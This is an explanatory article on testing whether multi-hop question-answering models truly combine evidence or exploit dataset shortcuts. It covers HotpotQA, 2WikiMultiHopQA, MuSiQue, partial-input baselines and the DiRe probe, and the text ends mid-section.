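# Testing whether multi-hop question-answering models reason jointly or exploit shortcuts, by removing part of the context

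## Why is a correct answer not proof of multi-hop reasoning?

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering a question by extracting and combining information over several steps of reasoning, as described in the survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022). Each step that supplies a needed piece of information is a hop. "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" takes two hops, one to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and one to find his date of birth. Researchers use such questions to test whether a language model can reason across documents, commonly by measuring the share it answers correctly. But a model can often reach the right answer without making every hop. One way to check whether it has skipped one is to remove part of the text and ask the question again.

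### The task and the three main datasets

Most of these tests use the reading-comprehension form of the task. The model receives a question and a fixed set of paragraphs, called the context (C), and does not have to search for anything. The supporting facts are the paragraphs or sentences in C that contain the information the question calls for, and the full set of them is F_s. The other paragraphs are distractors, which could mislead the model. A context is sufficient if it contains everything needed to answer the question.

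*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses the Radiohead question to explain bridge questions. Thom Yorke is the bridge entity, which the reader finds in the first hop and uses to start the second. A comparison question has no bridge entity. To answer "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" a reader has to find the number of teams for each player and compare them. Yang and colleagues noticed that careless wording can make a comparison question answerable from one article. Anyone with only the Iron Maiden article can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

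HotpotQA, the dataset by Yang and colleagues, has 112,779 questions, which crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In its distractor setting, each question comes with the two "gold" paragraphs that the worker saw and eight distractors retrieved by a keyword search using the question as the query. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions by hand and judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. This figure estimates what a careful human reader would need, and a model may need less.

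In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), Ho, Nguyen and colleagues used templates to generate the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA from Wikipedia text and the structured database Wikidata. Each question comes with ten paragraphs. Two of them are gold, or four when the question combines bridging with comparison, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" According to *Locate Then Ask* (2022), a paper on stepwise question answering, the questions require two to four hops. The annotations include the supporting sentences and the reasoning path, written as triples of subject, property and object.

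MuSiQue is smaller, with about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built it by chaining existing single-hop questions and filtering out chains in which a model could skip a step. Every question therefore comes with its component questions, their answers and the supporting paragraphs. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" breaks down into the place of his death (Belfast), the part of the UK that Belfast is in (Northern Ireland) and the currency used there (pound sterling). A larger version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones and has about 50,000 questions.

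All three datasets remain in use. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA as standard benchmarks for a new retrieval system. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) audits all three datasets with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

### How the answers earn their scores

Two scores are usual. Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is the same text as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and

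F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For example, one question in 2WikiMultiHopQA asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, and the reference answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". Suppose a model stops after the first hop and gives the father, "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter". Both answers have six words and share five, so P, R and F1 are all 5/6, or about 0.83, while exact match is 0. Suppose another model finds the right man but writes only "5th Earl of Exeter". All four of its words are in the reference, so P is 1, but R is 4/6, which makes F1 0.80. The wrong answer therefore gets a higher F1 than the right one. Most questions are less awkward than this one, but it is a reason to check exact match as well when a test depends on a single missing hop.

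Yang and colleagues asked models to identify the supporting sentences as well as answer the question. They defined a joint F1 that multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the chosen sentences, and does the same for recall. A model that guesses the answer but chooses the wrong sentences therefore scores badly. This catches some guessing, but a model can still score well without connecting the information in those sentences.

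### An answer without the first hop

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with the toy question "Which country got independence when the cold war started?" The context has five one-sentence facts. The two supporting facts are "The cold war started in 1947" and "India got independence from UK in 1947." The other three are distractors. "The war started in 1950" resembles the first supporting fact, "France finally got its independence" resembles the second, and "30 countries were involved in World War 2" has little to do with either.

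The intended route is to take the year 1947 from the Cold War fact and use it to identify the country, which gives the answer, India. A reader could also go the other way, from India's date to the war.

The question asks for a country that became independent at a particular time, and only one sentence in the context mentions a country, its independence and a date. The context gives no date for France, so a model can take a shortcut and answer "India" without identifying when the Cold War began.

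Asking this model for its supporting facts would not help either. It can separately find the only sentence about the Cold War and add it to the India sentence, which gives exactly F_s. The model then has the right answer and the right evidence without having used one fact to select the other. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, because the output is a simple combination of results from parts of the context, none of which holds all the supporting facts.

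A single extra distractor would remove this shortcut. If the context also stated that Ghana gained independence in 1957, there would be two dated candidates, and a model would need the year of the Cold War to choose between them. The number of hops a model needs therefore depends as much on the surrounding paragraphs as on the question.

The later MuSiQue paper includes a short calculation of how little a right answer may prove. Let p be the probability that a model gets a hop right when it has the previous hop's result, and r the probability that it gets the last hop right without that result. If the hops are independent, a model that works through all k hops succeeds with probability at most p^k, while a model that skips to the last hop succeeds with probability r, however long the chain is. With illustrative values of p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, the model that works through two hops succeeds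 at most 81% of the time, so it is at most about 1.16 times as likely to answer correctly as the model that skips. With four hops, it succeeds at most 66% of the time, less often than the model that skips, so adding hops does not by itself make a right answer better evidence of reasoning.

### Three ways past the intended chain

A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer that skips at least one intended hop. Tao and colleagues sort shortcuts into surface cues, unannotated evidence and recall of the answer.

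A model can answer the India question from a surface cue, because only one candidate is the type of answer the question calls for. The same thing happens in real data. Trivedi and colleagues give a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The first hop should identify Kurt Vonnegut. But the context mentions only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the novel without establishing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

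Unannotated evidence is text outside F_s that supplies what a supporting fact was meant to supply. One HotpotQA question reads "Both Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie sing which genre of music?" The supporting facts are the two singers' biographies, and the answer is country. A third paragraph, about a song that Diffie recorded, also calls him a country music artist but is not annotated as support. Without Diffie's biography, a model could still learn his genre from that paragraph. Such overlap is unsurprising because HotpotQA picks distractors for their similarity to the question. The word "both" also implies that the singers share a genre, so Drake's biography alone gives away the answer.

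The third way around multi-hop reasoning is memorized knowledge, which a model has from training and can use without the context. A model may know the whole answer, which researchers check by asking the question closed-book, with no context. It may also know only part of the chain. A model that knows where Belfast is and what currency is used there can answer the Billy Giles question once it has read that he died in Belfast, without the paragraphs for the second and third hops. It is not obvious that this should count against the model. If it remembers that the Cold War began in 1947 and matches that year with the date in the India sentence, it has joined two facts, although it relied on the text for only one of them.

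### What changes when a fact is gone

By any of these three routes, a model can still reach the right answer when a supporting fact is missing. In partial-context ablation, the researcher checks for this by removing one or more supporting facts and asking the same question again.

In the toy example, let f1 be the Cold War sentence and f2 the India sentence. Removing f1 leaves the context C \ {f1}. A model that used the year 1947 to choose India no longer has a basis for that choice, so unless it has memorized the date, it should become less confident, change its answer or decline to give one. A model that chose India because it was the only country given an independence date will still answer "India", since it did not use f1.

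Removing f2 instead takes the word "India" out of the text entirely, so any model that depends on the text will probably fail, whether or not it had joined the two facts. If a model still answers "India", it is probably answering from memory. For a bridge question, then, removing the earlier fact is the main way to tell a model that connects the hops from one that skips to the last.

After a fact is deleted, a correct answer is also easier to interpret than a wrong one. A correct answer shows that the model did not need the fact from that place in the text. If the answer is wrong, the fact may have mattered only because it contained the answer, or the model may be sensitive to any change in its input. Tao and colleagues guard against the second possibility by also deleting background text of similar length and checking that accuracy holds up.

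A supporting fact can be necessary in two senses. It is conceptually necessary if the context without it contains no sufficient path to the answer. It is behaviorally necessary for a given model if that model answers correctly with the full context but fails when the fact is removed. Conceptual necessity is a property of the text and does not guarantee behavioral necessity, which can differ between models. In the toy example, the date of the Cold War is conceptually necessary because nothing else in the context supplies it, but a model can still answer correctly without it.

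A test can ask the model to judge whether the context is sufficient, rather than checking its answer. When f1 is removed, the correct judgment is "insufficient", which requires detecting that information is missing. Trivedi and colleagues describe how the shortcut model fails this test. It keeps the India sentence, looks for a second supporting fact about the start of a war, and selects "The war started in 1950." It would have to compare the two sentences to detect that 1950 and 1947 do not match and that the pair cannot answer the question.

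The two measures can give conflicting results for the same model. A model that learned in training when the Cold War began may still answer "India" after f1 is removed, which the answer test cannot distinguish from a shortcut. The same model may also correctly classify the remaining text as insufficient.

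## What can be answered from part of the evidence?

In 2019, two groups of researchers tested multi-hop datasets with models that could not combine information from different parts of the context. When such a model answers correctly, it has either guessed or taken a shortcut. One of the groups also withheld a supporting paragraph from human readers. The models were small by current standards, so their scores don't indicate how well a 2026 system would do with the same text.

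### One paragraph at a time

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built single-paragraph BERT, a model based on Google's BERT language model. It reads the question with only one paragraph at a time. For each of the ten paragraphs in a HotpotQA context, it picks the most likely answer phrase and computes four scores, for "the answer is this phrase", "yes", "no" and "no answer here". The highest of the first three determines the paragraph's candidate answer. The model then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer here" score. In training, the target for that score is 0 for the paragraph that contains the answer and 1 for the rest.

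The model processes each paragraph independently. Comparing the ten scores is the only step that involves more than one paragraph, so all of the model's reasoning is disconnected.

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The intended first hop is to identify the animal as the bonobo from the reserve's paragraph, and the second is to find its former name, pygmy chimpanzee, in the bonobo's paragraph. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. The others describe nature reserves, islands and a French commune, so a model can find the former name without first identifying the animal in the reserve.

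Single-paragraph BERT scored 67.08 answer F1 on HotpotQA's validation set. On the public leaderboard of March 4, 2019, which uses the hidden test set, the best system that Min and colleagues list scored 69.76 and HotpotQA's own baseline scored 58.99. The comparison is not exact because the sets differ, but the baseline scored 58.28 on the validation set, which suggests that the two are about equally hard.

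### Readers with a paragraph missing

In their human study, Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another saw nine, without the gold paragraph that does not contain the answer, and scored 82.06. Removing that paragraph corresponds to deleting f1, the Cold War sentence, in the toy example. Even without the paragraph that was supposed to make the questions multi-hop, the second group scored about 94% as high as the first. Some readers may have already known a bridge entity or an answer, so the result does not reflect only shortcuts in the text.

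To find out why one paragraph was so often enough, Min and colleagues sorted another 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. They judged that 27% required multi-hop reasoning. One of these asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. The context describes several universities, so a reader needs Hefferline's biography to choose between them.

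Another 35% had weak distractors. One question asks which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had a government position, so the question can be answered without using the film. Single-paragraph BERT did well on this kind of matching even when most of the question was missing. Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, so the bonobo question became "What is the former name". The model's F1 fell only from 67.08 to 52.13.

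In 26% of the questions, the evidence was redundant. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded the Kaiser Ventures corporation. The company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the rest of the description. Better distractors would not fix this, because the question contains more clues than it needs.

A further 8% were single-hop questions, such as "When was Poison's album 'Shut Up, Make Love' released?", which can be answered from one sentence. Min and colleagues set aside the remaining 4% because the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous.

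Yang and colleagues reported that 92.0% of the validation questions were multi-hop, far more than 27%, but most of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A question can be compositional, meaning that its wording combines several facts, and still be answerable from one paragraph. The questions that Min and colleagues considered compositional include the multi-hop, weak-distractor and redundant-evidence groups, which add up to 88%. This matches the 92.0% only roughly, since that figure also covers comparison questions.

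Even the 27% may overstate how many questions a single-hop reader would get wrong. Min and colleagues point out that a model might do well by guessing among two or three candidates of the right type. That may be one reason the human score fell by only about five points when the first paragraph was missing.

### Comparison questions hold up better

Min and colleagues used rules to sort the comparison questions and classed 45% as multi-hop. One example is "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", which requires both birth dates. Single-paragraph BERT scored 54.46 F1 on the multi-hop questions, which is close to what guessing would achieve, since most comparison questions offer only two possible answers.

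For another 36%, whether one paragraph was enough depended on the context. "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" can be answered from one paragraph if it shows its subject is not a magazine, because the answer is then "no". If the subject is a magazine, the reader must also check the other paragraph. The model scored 56.16 on this group, also near chance.

It scored higher, at 70.54, on the 17% of questions that the rules classed as single-hop. An example is "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" Either writer's paragraph is enough to answer it, as with the Iron Maiden question that Yang and colleagues had warned about. The rules could not classify the remaining 2%.

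Single-paragraph BERT did badly on questions that require two paragraphs, so its high score on the whole dataset is unlikely to come from combining paragraphs.

### Harder distractors, and a model that adapts

If weak distractors make 35% of bridge questions easy, choosing stronger ones might fix those questions. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs for each question by keyword similarity and kept the eight with the lowest "no answer" scores from single-paragraph BERT, the ones most likely to mislead it. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. In a second version, they first filtered the 50 paragraphs by entity type, so that if a gold paragraph was about a person, for example, the distractors would be about people too. They then tested the original model and one retrained on the new distractors.

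| Distractors in the test | Original model, F1 | Retrained model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, matched by entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The original model's score fell by about 20 points on the adversarial distractors. The retrained model recovered most of that loss, although it still cannot process two paragraphs together, so the new contexts must contain other patterns that a single-paragraph model can learn. The initial drop therefore does not show that the adversarial distractors force multi-hop reasoning. Retraining also lowered the model's score on the original distractors by about eight points, so the model seems to have adapted to one way of choosing distractors and become worse at handling the other.

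Adding more distractors did not solve the problem either. When Min and colleagues gave the model 500 retrieved paragraphs per question, it scored only 39.12, largely because the search had missed the gold paragraphs. Adding the two gold paragraphs raised the score to 53.12. Later dataset builders had more success with other ways of choosing distractors.

### One sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their models further, to one sentence at a time. They also made the task easier by having the models pick a sentence that contains the answer instead of giving the answer itself.

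Their simpler "sentence-factored" model converts the question into a vector h_q and each sentence i into a vector h_i, and computes the score

S_i = h_iᵀ W h_q,

where W is a matrix of learned weights. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and training raises the total probability of the sentences that contain the answer. The sentences compete for the highest score, but none of them affects the vector of another. A stronger version, Factored BiDAF, also matches individual words in the question with words in the sentence before it computes a score.

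Chen and Durrett ran both models on HotpotQA and on WikiHop, a dataset of more than 40,000 questions. Each WikiHop question gives an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employer", and the model must choose the missing entity from a list of candidates. Factored BiDAF picked a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6.5% and 5.4% for picking sentences at random. The model did better on SQuAD, an older dataset in which few questions need more than one hop, reaching 88.0%.

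The 57.2% measures finding a sentence, while the 67.08 F1 of single-paragraph BERT measures giving an answer, so the two are not comparable. Chen and Durrett add that their test may overestimate what a single-hop model could do on HotpotQA, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers and choosing between them may take information from elsewhere. They believe such cases are a minority.

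One example of a shortcut is a question that asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader should first learn that the company is the Oberoi Group. But the answer sentence, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", shares so many words with the question that a model can select it without that step.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) gives a rule for counting such cases. The rule compares the question with the five words on either side of the answer, leaving out common words such as "with" and "in". The question has a word-overlap shortcut if at least two of the remaining words, and at least 65% of them, also occur in the question. In the Oberoi sentence, "head" and "office" remain and both are in the question, so it has this shortcut. By this rule, 151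 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in a small HotpotQA set have the shortcut, compared with 56 of 5,791 (1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Chen and Durrett also tested a model that was given only the question and the candidate answers, with no context. On WikiHop, this no-context model chose correctly 59.70% of the time, while three published systems that used the documents scored between 56.00% and 64.80%. In one question, which asks for the employer of a person called Navarro, only one candidate is an organization that could employ anyone. On a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, the no-context model scored 68.01%, compared with 68.75% and 70.01% for two models that used the paragraphs. Most of those two models' accuracy on this version was therefore possible without any evidence, although the wrong options were entities picked at random from the context, and better ones might have made the test harder.

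### The single-hop test of 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho and colleagues designed 2WikiMultiHopQA with these findings in mind. They discarded question templates that would produce single-hop or context-dependent comparisons, and chose distractors of the same entity types as the gold paragraphs. They then tested a single-hop BERT model, which scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They took the lower score as evidence that many of their questions need multi-hop reasoning.

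The way Ho and colleagues divided the data makes this gap hard to interpret. Before creating the validation and test sets, they tested a single-hop model on every question using five-fold cross-validation. Its average F1 was 86.7. They put the questions it solved, about 80% of the total, into the training set, and divided the rest between a harder training portion, the validation set and the test set. The evaluation questions are therefore ones that a single-hop model had failed.

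HotpotQA's validation and test sets also contain only questions that an earlier model had not answered confidently, but that model could read the full context. The 8.7 points may therefore reflect the choice of filter as much as the design of the questions. A score of 55.9 is fairly high for questions selected this way. Lucky guesses may account for part of it, since 31.2% of the dataset's answers are "yes" or "no".

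### A dataset that allows cheating and a model that cheats

Single-paragraph BERT came within three points of the best system on the leaderboard, but this does not show that the better system also found its answers in single paragraphs. Two models with similar average scores can answer different questions correctly, and on the same question one can take the shortcut while the other makes both hops. Trivedi and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper on disconnected reasoning that the work of 2019 had shown that some models can exploit shortcuts, but had not measured how much the models of the time did so.

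Experiments on natural language inference (NLI), a simpler task, show why the difference matters. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large NLI dataset, and their word choices often give away the label. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that a model trained on the hypotheses alone was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on the full pairs.

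Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether the full model relied on the same giveaways by taking examples that a restricted model had solved and rewriting the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that ignores the premise will still give the old label. The full model gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, and in 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It had therefore learned to use the premise, though not reliably, from data that it could often have solved without one. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a restricted model's success as a warning that full models might be ignoring the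 context, not as proof that they are.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tested models on ten datasets by replacing one part of the input with the same part of another example. In reading comprehension, a question paired with an unrelated paragraph should get "no answer", and a model that still gives its original answer is not using the paragraph. How much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less attentive as more worked examples were added to its prompt, even though its accuracy rose.

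Restricted models remain a good way to examine a dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends them for visual benchmarks, with the image withheld. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, for example, have the answer "2", which a model can learn without any visual input. To find out whether a particular model uses a cue, researchers have to change that model's input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, by moving one cue in the agent's record and leaving the error where it was. For multi-hop questions, the DiRe probe of Trivedi and colleagues can estimate how much disconnected reasoning any model does. Tao and colleagues deleted facts and found that annotated hops can still be unnecessary for the models of 2026.

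### When the restricted model fails

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset may still contain shortcuts even if a model that sees only part of the input scores poorly on it. The low score means only that this model found no usable pattern in the part it saw. An equally trivial pattern may be visible only when the parts are together.

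They demonstrate this with two altered versions of SNLI. In the first, they copy each example three times, once for each label, and replace the premise with the name of the label. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same input with three different labels, so it can do no better than chance. A model that sees the full input can score 100% by copying the label from the premise, without understanding the hypothesis. Someone who tested only a hypothesis-only model would wrongly conclude that the dataset was hard.

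A premise-only model would expose that trick, so the second version encodes the label in the combination of premise and hypothesis. Each premise gets one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis gets B, D or F. A with B means entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral. The other six pairs follow the same principle, so that every code word occurs with all three labels. Neither code word alone predicts the label, so the premise-only and hypothesis-only models both fail, while a full model only has to memorize nine pairs.

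Real data has milder versions of the same problem. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.10% accuracy. When they added only the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which other researchers would have called "hard". In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the added word is "camera", and the correct label is contradiction. The model gets it right without seeing what the premise says the boy is doing, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

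Filtering a dataset with restricted models therefore gives limited protection. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, used wrong answers selected to fool a group of such models. BERT, which was stronger and saw the full input, then solved it easily.

The same caution applies to 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues trained several restricted models on 20,000 questions from each dataset. A model that read one paragraph at a time scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the second dataset again seemed somewhat harder to answer from single paragraphs. Another model, given all ten paragraphs but not the question, scored 18.4 on HotpotQA and 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it also identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. The supporting paragraphs in 2WikiMultiHopQA must therefore be distinguishable from the distractors even without the question.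 This may be because the first supporting paragraph in a bridge question always names the subject of the second, while the distractors need not mention each other. A model that reads one paragraph at a time could not detect such a link.

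## How does the DiRe probe measure disconnected reasoning?

To test models that can read the whole context, Trivedi and colleagues restrict the text instead of the model. In their DiRe probe, they divide the supporting facts so that the model never sees all of them together, then check whether the model's separate results can be combined into the correct output.

### Splitting the supporting facts

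The researcher divides the facts in F_s into two non-empty parts, A and B, with no overlap. The model gets the same question twice, once with the context C \ A and once with C \ B, and both contexts keep the distractors. A fixed rule then combines the two outputs, and the researcher scores the result against the reference in the usual way.

The model meets the DiRe condition on a question if the combined output is correct for at least one such division. This is a bad sign because neither context held all the supporting facts, so the model could not use a fact in A to select or interpret a fact in B.

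The combination rule must not involve any reasoning, or a success could be due to the rule. Trivedi and colleagues call it trivial combination and define it separately for each task. For answers, the rule keeps whichever of the model's two answers has the higher confidence score. For supporting facts, it takes the union, meaning every fact that the model selected in at least one of the two contexts.

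Because the distractors stay in place, the probe can detect shortcuts that a single-paragraph model could not take. In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2023) discuss a question about when a 2008 presidential candidate stopped serving in the US Senate. The question identifies the candidate by his director of research, Devorah Adler. A reader should learn from Adler's paragraph that the candidate was Barack Obama. But a model can also find Obama's paragraph by elimination. If no other paragraph gives a period of years, Obama's must be the supporting fact. The model has to compare the paragraph with the distractors but needs nothing from Adler's paragraph, so it can still take this shortcut when her paragraph is missing.

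### The India question with confidence scores

The toy question about the Cold War has two supporting facts, f1 (the Cold War sentence) and f2 (the India sentence), so there is only one way to divide them. The table gives invented confidence scores for two models. The shortcut model looks for the only country with an independence date. The connecting model first looks up the year the Cold War began.

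| Context | Shortcut model | Connecting model |
|---|---|---|
| Without f1 (Cold War) | India, 0.90 | India, 0.30 |
| Without f2 (India) | France, 0.40 | France, 0.45 |
| Combined answer | India (right) | France (wrong) |

The shortcut model never used f1, so it answers "India" just as confidently without it. Without f2, the context has no dated candidate, and the model answers "France" with less confidence. The rule selects the more confident answer, "India", so the model scores 1 on the probe. The connecting model lacks the year in one context and the country in the other. It guesses with low confidence both times, and the wrong guess happens to be the more confident one, so it scores 0.

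The second result could easily have been different. If the connecting model's confidence in France had been 0.25, "India" would have had the higher score, at 0.30, and the model would have met the DiRe condition by guessing. This is possible because the rule compares the two scores but sets no minimum for either. The opposite error is also possible. A shortcut model that is badly overconfident about France will fail the probe and so seem to connect the facts.

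For supporting facts, the shortcut model would ideally select only f2 in the context without f1, and only f1 in the context without f2, so that the union is exactly F_s. But a model trained only on examples with two supporting facts will probably select two in each context. It might add "The war started in 1950" to the India sentence, and "France finally got its independence" to the Cold War sentence. The union then contains four sentences, two of them correct, so precision is 2/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0. These scores partly hide the fact that the model found both supporting facts separately.

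### Three or more supporting facts

With more supporting facts there are more ways to divide them. Each of k facts can go into A or B, which makes 2^k arrangements. Two of these leave a part empty, and swapping the names A and B makes no difference, so the number of divisions is

(2^k − 2) / 2 = 2^(k−1) − 1.

This gives 1 division for two facts, 3 for three and 7 for four. Each division needs two contexts, so the model answers each question 2, 6 or 14 times. The question's probe score is the highest score among its divisions, because one successful division is enough to meet the condition.

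Trivedi and colleagues explain why every division is necessary with a diagram of a question that has three supporting facts. In one case, the model uses two of the facts together but treats the third separately. If the researcher tried only the divisions that separate those two, the model would fail each time and seem to have connected all three.

For example, in the Billy Giles question from MuSiQue, paragraph g1 gives his place of death (Belfast), g2 gives the part of the UK that Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and g3 gives the currency used there (pound sterling). A model could use the name Belfast from g1 to select g2, but select g3 only because no other paragraph in the context is about a currency.

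| Division | Facts selected in each context | Union |
|---|---|---|
| {g1} and {g2, g3} | g3 without g1; g1 without g2 and g3 | g1, g3 |
| {g2} and {g1, g3} | g1 and g3 without g2; none without g1 and g3 | g1, g3 |
| {g3} and {g1, g2} | g1 and g2 without g3; g3 without g1 and g2 | g1, g2, g3 |

The model recovers the full set only under the last division, which is the only one that keeps g1 and g2 together. It connected the place of death to the part of the UK but skipped the connection to the currency. Under the DiRe condition, this counts as disconnected reasoning because the model never used the whole chain.

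### One probe, two scores

Trivedi and colleagues use the same probe to examine models and datasets, with different training and different formulas. The DiRe score of a model estimates how much of its score on the original dataset it could have earned by disconnected reasoning. Let s(q) be the model's score on question q with the full context and p(q) its probe score on the same question. For N questions,

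DiRe(model) = (1/N) Σ min(s(q), p(q)).

The DiRe score uses the lower of the model's full-context and probe scores on each question, because a model sometimes does better on the probe than on the original question. Suppose it scores 1 on one question with the full context and 0.5 on the probe, and 0 on another with the full context and 1 on the probe. The averages are 0.5 with the full context and 0.75 on the probe, so using the probe average would attribute more points to disconnected reasoning than the model earned with the full context. The minimum is 0.5 for the first question and 0 for the second, which gives a DiRe score of 0.25. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.25 of the full-context score to combining facts.

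For this use, the model should ideally not be trained on the probe, since the aim is to learn about the model as it is. But it may then do badly because it was never trained on such contexts, as with the surplus sentences in the India example. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also test it after further training on 1% or 5% of the probe data, to adapt it to the new contexts without changing its original behavior much.

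The DiRe score of a dataset estimates how much a strong model could earn by disconnected reasoning if it learned to do so. Here the researcher trains the strongest available type of model on the probe itself. The training labels give the supporting facts that remain in each context, and also the answer if one of those facts contains it. The score is simply the average probe score:

DiRe(dataset) = (1/N) Σ p*(q),

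where p* is the probe score of the model trained this way. There is no minimum, because the dataset's score does not have to explain any particular model's success on the original questions.

Like the success of single-paragraph BERT, a high DiRe score for a dataset does not establish that a particular model takes the available shortcuts.

### Results on HotpotQA

In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to HotpotQA, where F_s is the two gold paragraphs and can be divided in only one way for each question. They compared XLNet, a large language model from 2019, with their own version of the HotpotQA paper's baseline, a much simpler recurrent network that processes text in sequence.

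XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 with the full context. Its DiRe score accounted for 54.4 of those points, leaving 17.5, or about a quarter, for combining facts. These figures are averages over tests that used 0%, 1% and 5% of the probe data for training, which gave nearly the same results. The recurrent network had an answer F1 of 60.2, with about as many points left for combining facts as XLNet. By this measure, almost all of XLNet's 11.7-point improvement over the recurrent network came from better disconnected reasoning.

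The pattern was similar when the models also had to find the supporting evidence. On a joint score for the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the recurrent network, but the part of the score credited to combining facts was only 3 points higher. Across the five measures Trivedi and colleagues used, this part ranged from 10.5 to 21.6 points for XLNet.

Training XLNet on the probe gave HotpotQA DiRe scores of 59.8 F1 for answers, 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. Given the full context, the ordinary XLNet model scored 83.9 on supporting sentences, only 8.2 points higher. A model could therefore find most of the supporting facts one at a time, without ever having both paragraphs together.

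Guo and colleagues later used the probe on four models, including DFGN and HGN, two graph networks designed to explicitly link pieces of information from the context. The table shows their answer F1 on HotpotQA.

| Model | Full context | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| DFGN | 71.7 | 44.5 | 27.2 |
| HGN | 73.3 | 47.0 | 26.3 |

The differences are all within 1.3 points, so on this evidence the graph networks combined facts no more often than the plain language models. But the difference for XLNet is 8.4 points larger than the 17.5 in the 2020 paper. The dataset and probe were the same, so the result must depend a good deal on how researchers train and test a model, which makes small differences between papers weak evidence about the models themselves.

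Guo and colleagues' supporting-fact scores also fit the earlier concern about surplus selections. BERT's F1 for supporting paragraphs fell from 94.1 with the full context to 73.9 on the probe, while exact match fell from 86.1 to 17.3. A union that contains both gold paragraphs and one extra has an F1 of 0.80 and an exact match of 0, so in many of its exact-match failures, BERT may have found both gold paragraphs separately and added another.

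### A model that cannot combine paragraphs

Trivedi and colleagues checked the probe on a model that reasons only in a disconnected way. They trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, like single-paragraph BERT, but also returns the two most likely supporting paragraphs as evidence. If the probe works, this model's DiRe score should be about equal to its ordinary score. The model's answer F1 was 67.4 on the original questions and nearly the same on the probe.

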